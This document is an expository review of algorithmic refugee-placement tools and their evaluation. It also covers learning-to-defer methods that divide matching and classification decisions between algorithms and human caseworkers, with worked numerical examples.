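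Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a refugee population in which no reassignment could raise total employment. They copied the main features of the American data, including 43 locations. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and reassigned 1,000 others. With the kind of model GeoMatch used, the replay method estimated gains of around 60%.

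The usual checks did not solve the problem. Annie's developers had retrained their model on many random resamples of the data and found that the gains stayed almost the same. In the simulation, models of Annie's type passed this test even though their estimated gains were false, because every retrained model repeated the same errors. This shows that replay can produce a large estimated gain whether or not there is a real one, though Bastani and colleagues note that it does not prove GeoMatch or Annie ineffective.

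The GeoMatch team replied in May with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They re-estimated the American gains using the real outcomes of refugees whom officers happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. If a town received 2% of all refugees, each such refugee there counts 50 times, to stand in for those whom officers sent elsewhere. This method doesn't rely on the model's predictions, but its result depends on a small number of people. The team also tried two methods that combine real outcomes with predictions. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

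| Method | Original data | Updated data for 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only (the old method) | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Real outcomes only | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Both combined | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Both combined, with different weights | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

The original gain was probably not just an artefact, because every estimate is positive and the old method doesn't look consistently too optimistic. Its size is still very uncertain, since gains of 3 and 14 points both fall within every interval in the table. The rows also use largely the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate studies would be.

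The new estimates still depend on two assumptions. The first is that officers did not choose towns using facts that affect employment but are missing from the data. The team checked this with the agency, and it is plausible for officers who never met the refugees. The second is that one refugee's placement doesn't affect another's chances. This is more doubtful, because an optimiser might send 30 cooks to a town where three had quickly found work. *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (2024) also warns that many arrivals at one office in a short time can overburden its caseworkers. Past records can't show what would happen if the software concentrated people in ways that officers never had.

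### Field trials

A randomised trial on new arrivals would avoid most of these problems, and Bansak and colleagues called for one in their original article. Later that year, the Immigration Policy Lab (2018), the research group behind GeoMatch, announced a pilot with Switzerland's migration office. According to Swissinfo, the office planned to use the algorithm to place 1,000 asylum seekers and compare them with a control group.

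No employment results from this trial seem to have been published by late 2026. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023, updated March 2024) quotes the Swiss justice minister, Beat Jans, confirming that testing had gone on for several years. Jans cited the researchers' prediction of higher employment, not a measured increase. Some delay is unavoidable if the aim is to have people in work in their third year, but the first people placed should have reached that point well before 2026. The GeoMatch team's reply to its critics also cited no trial results, although these would have been much stronger evidence than another analysis of old records.

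When results appear, they will need to account for any placements that staff changed. An expert report published by the Swiss Parliament (2024) found that staff could adjust and override Switzerland's ordinary distribution software, and that the documentation omitted several settings. If staff also moved some people out of the cantons that GeoMatch chose, researchers should still count those people in the GeoMatch group, because leaving them out could make the algorithm look better or worse than it was.

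The Netherlands has tried since 2016 to place refugees where their prospects for work or study are best, according to *Een passende plek voor statushouders?* (2024), a study by WODC, the justice ministry's research centre. The Dutch asylum reception agency, COA, began a GeoMatch pilot in 2021. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024) still listed the tool as in development in August 2024, and the project entered a trial phase the next year. VNG (2025), the association of Dutch municipalities, described a planned change in the law that would end COA's role in matching refugees to municipalities. Even if the trial goes well, this would remove the decision that GeoMatch is meant to inform. The change had no start date yet.

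The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* lists four American agencies among the project's partners and dates the pilot to 2020. The United States cut refugee admissions sharply in 2025, and it is unclear whether these agencies or HIAS still use the software. An optimiser adds little when few people arrive and most communities have room. A long gap also makes the predictions less reliable, because the models learn from recent arrivals. An agency that restarted after several years would rely on records from a different job market, perhaps for communities where it no longer had an office.

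### When the optimiser does worse than the officers

A model that predicts employment well for past placements can predict badly for new ones. For example, if officers sent mostly nurses to a town with a large hospital, there is little data on how a farmer would do there. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) examines how often an optimiser with such errors would leave a group of refugees worse off than the officers' placements did. The paper counts a group as harmed if fewer of its members would have found work under the optimiser's placements. This applies counterfactual harm to the group's total, so one person's gain can offset another's lost job.

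Their remedy starts with past groups of refugees whose employment outcomes are known. If everyone who found work stays where the officers placed them, reassigning the others can't reduce the number of people employed, because none of the others had found work. Lee and colleagues then look for the smallest change to the predictions that would make the optimiser produce such an assignment by itself.

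Suppose the model gives these chances for two refugees and two towns with one place each:

| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The optimiser would put R in Town 2 and S in Town 1, for a total of 1.0. But the officers had put R in Town 1, where R found a job, and S in Town 2, where S did not. Keeping R in Town 1 leaves only Town 2 for S, and the predictions for that assignment total 0.8. The adjustment therefore has to add slightly more than 0.2 in total to these two predictions, for example by raising R's chance in Town 1 to just over 0.7 and S's in Town 2 to just over 0.3.

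For larger groups, the new prediction for each pair in the desired assignment is

new prediction = u + v + a tiny amount

where u and v are values for the refugee and the town that come out of the optimiser's own calculation. Roughly, v is what one more place in that town would add to the predicted total, and u is what the refugee adds once the town's place is paid for. Together they are just high enough to match the pair's best alternatives, so the tiny amount tips the choice. All other predictions stay the same. An adjusted number can exceed 1, so it works as a ranking device and is no longer a true probability.

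This guarantee holds only in hindsight, because nobody knows who will find work when a new group arrives. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second model on past groups to estimate the adjustments for new ones. They couldn't get real refugee records, so they used public statistics to create 5,000 groups of 100 artificial refugees and ten locations. They made the predictions 60% too high for half the locations and 60% too low for the rest, which turns a true chance of 20% into either 32% or 8%. To simulate the officers' placements, they started with the best possible placements and shuffled some at random. The table shows the percentage of test groups that would have been worse off under each optimiser.

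| Share of officers' placements shuffled | Original predictions | Adjusted predictions | True chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 69.2% | 0% |
| 25% | 55.0% | 45.4% | 23.6% |
| 50% | 41.0% | 33.9% | 13.6% |
| 75% | 24.8% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| All | 15.6% | 16.0% | 6.0% |

Even an optimiser that knew everyone's true chances would sometimes have done worse than the officers, because their placements could turn out well by luck. The adjustment helped most when the officers were good but not perfect, and not at all when they placed people at random. That limits its value for the systems GeoMatch set out to improve. Swiss placement was random by design, and American officers mostly went by free capacity, so both were probably closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. The adjustment is more useful to an agency whose officers choose well, but such an agency also has less reason to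 replace them.

Lee and colleagues tested software only as a full replacement for the officers, and they suggest studying software that supports officers instead. Such software could leave some people for an officer to place, an approach that a later experiment tried with hospital appointments.

### A narrow aim and missing preferences

Employment after 90 days is the only outcome that American agencies must report, according to *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020). It is a proxy for a successful new life, which also depends on health, housing, education and friends. An engineer might be more likely to find work within 90 days in a town with a meat-packing plant than in a city with engineering firms, and the software would then choose the town.

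GeoMatch's developers reply that early work often leads to later work. In the Swiss data, people with a job at the end of their first year were 62 percentage points more likely to have one a year later than those without one, and 43 points more likely the year after that. But people who find work quickly may have skills that would have got them a job later anyway, so this link doesn't show that refugees do better in the long run in towns where they find work quickly. The Swiss version avoids much of this problem by aiming for employment in the third year, and its projected gains were also large when the researchers used the second or fourth year instead. American agencies could not do the same because nobody systematically tracked refugees for that long.

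The software could optimize for other outcomes if agencies had the data. Ahani and colleagues mention health, education and household income. Someone would then have to decide how much a job is worth compared with good health care. That decision is now implicit in the choice to count only jobs.

Neither system asks refugees where they want to live. WODC notes that refugees in the Netherlands can't choose their town either, because the government spreads them evenly across the country. Families know things about themselves that no database contains, such as whether they have always lived in a city or have a close friend in Ohio. A predicted match is of little use if the family dislikes the town and leaves after a month.

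The developers of both systems accept that preferences matter but say that nobody collects them systematically. Ahani and colleagues add that refugees may not trust officials with honest answers, and may not know enough to rank dozens of unfamiliar towns. These are real difficulties, and Chilean parents had trouble naming more than a few schools even in their own area. It is also hard to design a system in which nobody gains by misstating their preferences.

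They are weaker reasons for not asking refugees about their preferences at all. Ahani and colleagues suggest a questionnaire at the orientation that refugees attend before they travel, with questions about city or country life, climate, crime and schools. Bansak and colleagues point out that GeoMatch could then maximise a weighted average of preferences and predicted employment. The weight would be a political choice, and an agency could test several values on past arrivals to see how much each would reduce the number of predicted jobs.

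## An experiment in splitting appointments between an algorithm and people

Three of the researchers who tested software as a full replacement for refugee officers later helped design CoMatch, a system that makes only some of the matches in each batch and leaves the rest to a person. Computer scientists call this deferral. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* describes CoMatch and an experiment in which 800 people booked patients into appointments at a fictional hospital.

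In the more common arrangement, software recommends a decision and a person can override it, so the person has to work out when the software is wrong. With deferral, the algorithm makes some of the matches itself and leaves the person a shorter list of people to match to the remaining places. The person has no recommendations to check or over-rely on, but can't correct the matches the algorithm has already made.

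### Which matches the algorithm keeps

CoMatch solves the assignment problem with one extra condition. For a batch of n people, b is the number left to a person. The optimiser still looks for the highest total score within each place's capacity, but it must make exactly n − b matches:

sum of x(i,j) = n − b

where x(i,j) is again 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With b = 0, the algorithm places everyone. With b = n, the person does. The extra condition doesn't make the problem much harder, because the researchers prove that a standard linear program always has a best solution in which nobody is split between two places.

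To see why a split can help, we can add two applicants, R and S, and two places to the first example with P and Q. The table shows everyone's true chance of success. The algorithm's scores are correct except for the four in brackets.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 (scored 0.4) | 0.3 (scored 0.5) |
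| S | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 (scored 0.5) | 0.6 (scored 0.4) |

Working alone, the algorithm correctly puts P in place 2 and Q in place 1. But it puts R in place 4 and S in place 3, because its scores for those matches add up to 1.0, while its scores for the alternative add up to only 0.8. The true total for all four matches is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.5.

A caseworker who knows all the true chances but takes the best remaining pair each time does no better. The caseworker puts P in place 1, R in place 3 and S in place 4, which leaves place 2 for Q. The total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.5. The caseworker places R and S correctly but repeats the official's earlier mistake with P.

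With b = 2, the algorithm makes the two matches with the highest total score, P in place 2 and Q in place 1. The caseworker then puts R in place 3 and S in place 4. The total is 2.9, the highest possible.

| People left to the caseworker (b) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

No other value of b helps. With b = 1, the algorithm misplaces R or S before the caseworker starts. With b = 3, the algorithm makes only its highest-scoring match, which wrongly puts P in place 1. An agency that guessed b could easily gain nothing.

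### Learning how many to defer

CoMatch finds b by trial and error. In each round, the software picks a value of b, the algorithm and a person complete one batch, and the software records how many people benefited. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but trying the others costs money.

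CoMatch uses a standard method called UCB1. For each value of b, it calculates

index = average result so far + √(2 × ln T ÷ number of times tried)

where T is the planned number of rounds, and it picks the b with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for values that the software has rarely tried.

For example, a clinic might plan 2,000 rounds and measure the share of patients who attend. If b = 10 has averaged 0.70 over 400 rounds, its index is 0.70 + 0.19 = 0.89. If b = 15 has averaged 0.60 over 100 rounds, its index is 0.60 + 0.39 = 0.99, so the clinic tries 15 next. The bonus for 15 shrinks with more trials, and the clinic returns to 10 unless the results for 15 improve.

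In theory, the average loss from trying inferior values approaches zero over many rounds, but that may take too long to be useful. The researchers ran the method for 2,000 rounds by replaying schedules that participants had already completed, but a clinic with one batch a week would need 38 years to run as many. An agency could speed this up by testing only a few values, such as 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. It would still have to wait for outcomes, which takes a clinic only days but could take a housing agency a year.

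### The appointment experiment

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform. Of the 856 people who took part, 56 failed attention checks. The other 800 each completed eight tasks, 6,400 in total.

A full task had 20 patients and ten half-day slots from Monday to Friday, with room for two patients in each. The algorithm first placed up to 15 of the patients, and the participant had two minutes to place the remaining 5 to 20. The researchers didn't test leaving only 1 to 4 patients to the participant because they had found those tasks trivial. Participants saw a running score for their schedule and a grid in which darker green meant a patient was more likely to attend. They did not see the algorithm's matches. Everyone who finished earned £2, and the best 4% got another £8.

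The grid showed each patient's true chance of attending, but the algorithm's scores depended only on the slot and on which of three types the patient belonged to. For the first type, the true chances for Monday morning averaged 40%. The settings imply that about two in five of these patients had a chance below 10% and about one in five had a chance above 90%, but the algorithm used 40% for all of them. For Monday afternoon it used 50%, which was close to the true chance for nearly everyone of that type. The algorithm therefore scored the afternoon higher for every such patient, while participants could pick out the ones who would almost certainly come in the morning.

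The expected number of patients attending rose as participants matched more of the 20 patients to appointments themselves, peaked when they matched 18 (b = 18) and the algorithm matched the other two, and then declined.

The researchers also ranked participants by their results and looked for the best b in each group:

| Group | Participants | Best b |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 320 | 20 |
| Middle 20% | 160 | 15 |
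| Bottom 40% | 320 | 18 |

The bottom group's best b was higher than the middle group's, although weaker participants might be expected to need more help. The researchers explain that the bottom group did consistently poorly whenever b was above 10, so no value in that range stood out. The algorithm alone also did slightly worse than these participants alone, so it could do little to help even them. The middle group's result rests on only about 80 attempts at each value of b.

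The results depended heavily on how the researchers handled unfinished schedules. When participants ran out of time, the researchers put the leftover patients into the free slots at random. If they instead left those patients without an appointment, the bottom group's best b fell from 18 to 10, and the algorithm alone did much better than these participants alone. Random placement had hidden much of the harm of giving slow people too much work. The researchers did not test letting the algorithm place whoever was left after two minutes, which a real clinic would probably want to try first.

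### A guarantee of doing no worse

The researchers guarantee that, with the best value of b, the combination does at least as well on average as the person or the algorithm alone. This is because the options for b include 0, which leaves everything to the algorithm, and n, which leaves everything to the person. The guarantee would hold even if every split in between were harmful, because the best b would then be 0 or n.

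Complementarity requires the combination to do better than either people or the algorithm alone, and only an experiment can show that. The experiment showed it for participants as a whole but not for the top group, who did best with b = 20, the setting that switches the algorithm off. A clinic would still benefit from learning that its best schedulers don't need the system.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over many batches, once the clinic knows the best b. It doesn't cover the rounds spent trying worse values, and the best value may change when experienced staff leave or the clinic allows more time. In the experiment, participants who finished every schedule did almost as well as possible even with all 20 patients, so much of the decline after b = 18 probably came from people who ran out of time. An extra minute per schedule might have removed most of the benefit of the split.

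A more basic limitation is that the computer already had the participants' better information. An optimiser using the true chances would have found the best schedule immediately, without a participant. The researchers withheld these numbers from the algorithm to imitate the private information that staff in real offices often have. A receptionist may know, for example, that a patient's daughter can drive her to the hospital only on Tuesdays.

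But the receptionist could also enter that fact and rerun the optimiser, much as refugee officers at HIAS could lock one placement and have the software rearrange the others. In the four-person example, correcting the scores for R and S gives 2.9 without any split. The experiment tested neither this design nor the usual one, in which people see the algorithm's matches and can change them. It therefore shows that splitting a batch can help people who have better information and too little time, but not that splitting is the best way to combine people with an algorithm.

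### How many decisions, and which ones

UCB1 chooses the number of decisions to defer. The algorithm's scores then determine which people the caseworker sees, but these scores may not reliably show where a caseworker is needed. If P cannot get to place 2 in the mornings, P's true chance there might be 0.3 instead of 0.8. With b = 2, the algorithm still sends P to place 2, and the caseworker who knows about P's travel problem never sees the file. The total falls to 2.4, slightly below the 2.5 the caseworker would achieve alone.

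*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* describes the matches that the algorithm keeps as the ones it is most certain about, but a high score is not the same as a certain one. Someone with a well-established 10% chance in every slot will tend to be left to the caseworker, who cannot improve that chance. In the experiment, the true chance behind a 40% score for Monday morning could be near 0% or near 100%, so a participant's information was far more useful there than for an afternoon slot scored at 50%. The algorithm also gave all patients of the same type identical scores, so it chose arbitrarily which of them to keep.

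The researchers acknowledge that future systems should choose which decisions to defer as well as how many. Other researchers have studied how to choose which to defer for years, though mostly for decisions in which people aren't competing for the same places.

### Deferring one case at a time

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the field back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. In the simplest approach, software hands a person any case in which its confidence is too low. David Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this ignores whether the person would do any better, since a blurred scan may be as hard for a radiologist as for a model. They proposed learning to defer, which trains the model and the deferral rule together and accounts for the person's errors.

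Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag improved the training method in 2020. Their version doesn't count the model's mistakes on cases it defers to people, so the model can specialise in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues think this is unsuitable for real offices, because if half the staff are ill, the model has to decide cases it wasn't trained to decide well.

Relying on confidence can lead to worse decisions even when that confidence is accurate on average. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* concerns yes-or-no predictions by two or more parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. It shows that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a decision will in some situations do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule almost always follows the same party.

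An invented example with 175 tenants shows how this can happen. A caseworker and a model each estimate the chance that a tenant will keep their flat for a year.

| Tenants | Caseworker's estimate | Model's estimate | Kept the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 90% | 90% | All |
| 15 | 90% | 40% | None |
| 15 | 40% | 90% | None |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | All |

The caseworker and the model are both calibrated. Of the 150 tenants the caseworker puts at 90%, 135 keep their flats, and of the 25 at 40%, ten do. The same is true of the model. If each predicts "yes" above 50%, each is wrong about 25 tenants. Following whichever of them is more confident would be wrong about 40, because the more confident one is mistaken every time they disagree. Their confidence doesn't show how their errors relate, but an agency with records of both sets of estimates and the outcomes could learn to predict "no" whenever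 they disagree, and would then be wrong about only ten.

Later researchers extended learning to defer from one person to a team. The ideal rule for a team gives each case to the model or the staff member most likely to be right. If one staff member is more accurate than the model and all their colleagues on every kind of case, the rule gives that person every case, which no office could put into practice.

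Alves and colleagues dealt with this by limiting each person's workload. In their system, DeCCaF, one model predicts the answer and another estimates how likely each member of staff is to get it right. An optimiser then distributes the whole batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of errors within those limits. The second model needs only one person's past decision on each case, which is what offices normally have, while earlier methods for teams needed everyone's opinion on every case. In tests on fraud alerts, the cost of errors was 8.4% lower on average than with the alternatives, but the nine fraud analysts were simulated.

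### Putting a price on staff time

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) consider an office that doesn't yet know who is good at which tasks. Their method has to learn this as work arrives, while still giving each decision maker a fixed share, such as 20% for a caseworker and 80% for a model.

With full knowledge of everyone's abilities, the best rule is to give a case with features x to the decision maker with the highest value of

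μ(x) − λ

Here μ(x) is that decision maker's chance of being right about such a case, and λ is a penalty for using their time, which economists call a shadow price because nobody pays it. The office sets each penalty just high enough to bring that person's or model's share of the work down to the limit.

Suppose 80 of 100 cases are easy and 20 are hard, and a caseworker has time for 20. The caseworker gets 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones right, while the model gets 94% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones right.

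| Cases given to the caseworker | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 20 easy cases, where the caseworker is most accurate | 86.4 |
| 20 cases at random | 87.2 |
| 20 hard cases | 90.2 |

The caseworker should get the hard cases, despite being wrong about a quarter of them, because the caseworker improves most on the model there. The same reasoning put Q in place 1, although P would have done better there. The caseworker's advantage is 0.01 on easy cases and 0.20 on hard ones, so setting any value between those two on the caseworker's time for each case produces this division.

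In practice the office knows neither the chances nor the prices. Wu and colleagues estimate the chances from results, using a statistical model for each decision maker that they update after every case. For the prices they use a running count of how far each decision maker has gone over their share, which they call a virtual queue:

new queue = old queue + (1 if they got this case, otherwise 0) − their share

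If the result is negative, the queue is set to zero. Each new case goes to the decision maker with the highest value of

estimated chance of being right − η × queue

where η controls how strictly the method enforces the shares. Wu and colleagues mostly used 0.5. With that value, and shares of 20% and 80%, four cases might go as follows. C stands for the caseworker and M for the model.

| Case | Chance of being right (C, M) | Queue (C, M) | Value (C, M) | Goes to |
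|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.7 | Caseworker |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0 | 0.5, 0.7 | Model |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3 | Caseworker |
| 4 | 0.9, 0.4 | 1.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.4 | Model |

The caseworker's first case raises their queue to 0.8, so the model gets the second, identical case. The third goes to the caseworker despite the queue, because the model does much worse on it. The limits also help the method learn how well each person and the model perform, because all of them keep getting some cases.

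Cases 3 and 4 are equally hard for the model, but only case 3 gets a caseworker. Such differences average out over thousands of scans or photographs, but an applicant for housing could reasonably complain that a person considered someone else's file instead of theirs because of the order in which the files arrived. An agency could reduce this problem by collecting cases into batches and dividing each batch between the model and caseworkers. Wu and colleagues found that batches of 100 gave slightly better results than single cases in one test, though batching adds a delay.

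In all of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the method made fewer errors than dividing cases at random in the same shares. One experiment used medical images from a hospital and two classifiers that the researchers had trained on data from two other hospitals. When each classifier received half the images, the error rate was about 23%, lower than either classifier's own. An optimistic benchmark, which had learned each classifier's strengths from the test data, reached 16%. Another experiment paired a human annotator with an image classifier on distorted photographs, and the method again beat random division. However, the researchers note that their combinations don't always outperform the better decision maker. Even with this method, a hospital that must give half its scans to the weaker one may make more errors than if the better one read them all.

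The method also depends on learning promptly whether each decision was right, and it treats every case separately. If it gave P's file to a caseworker and Q's to a model, both might assign place 1. CoMatch avoids such clashes by making its matches together and passing on only the places still free, but it doesn't learn which people a caseworker would place better. A housing or transplant agency would need a method that avoids clashes and also learns this.

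### Long queues and missing feedback

A fixed share does not adjust to how busy staff are. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a platform where posts waiting for human review may stay online and do harm. Their rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from deciding without a review exceeds an estimate of the delay the review would cause, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. The busier reviewers are, the higher the expected loss must be for a post to get a review.

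Lykouris and Weng also show why borderline scores are a poor way to choose cases for review. If half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm and the other half do 1 unit of good, the average is zero and the type is as borderline as possible. Leaving all of these posts online causes an avoidable loss of 0.5 per post. For a second type, 90% do 5 units of good and 10% do 20 units of harm. The average is clearly positive, so a simple threshold would approve them all, but the avoidable loss is 2 per post. Reviewing a post of the second type is therefore worth four times as much. For the same reason, CoMatch might do better if it deferred the people whose true chances vary most around their scores.

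Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to a language model that can defer questions to an expert. Their tests set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. If the expert were always free, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. But the expert finished a question in only 35% of rounds, which lowers the threshold to at most 69%, and it falls further as the queue grows.

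Using such a threshold requires an estimate of how reliable the model is. Saketos and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times and counted how often it gave the same answer. On a set of medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, one small model was right only 79% of the time and an even smaller one 68%. A system that treated the level of agreement as the chance of being right lost 20 to 65 times as much through bad deferral decisions as the best version of their method, which learned from the expert's reviews.

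But the system can check whether an answer was right only if it sends the question to the expert. If a few early reviews happen to make the model look reliable, the system may stop deferring such questions, and the mistake would then go undetected. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by setting their estimate of the model's accuracy to the lowest value that is still plausible given the reviews so far. The system therefore defers more at first and less as reviews accumulate.

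Other recent work removes assumptions that few offices could meet. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for staff who work shifts and become less accurate when tired. Training normally requires every expert's answer to every example. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) queries at most one expert per example, and it matched the standard method's accuracy with less than 40% of the queries.
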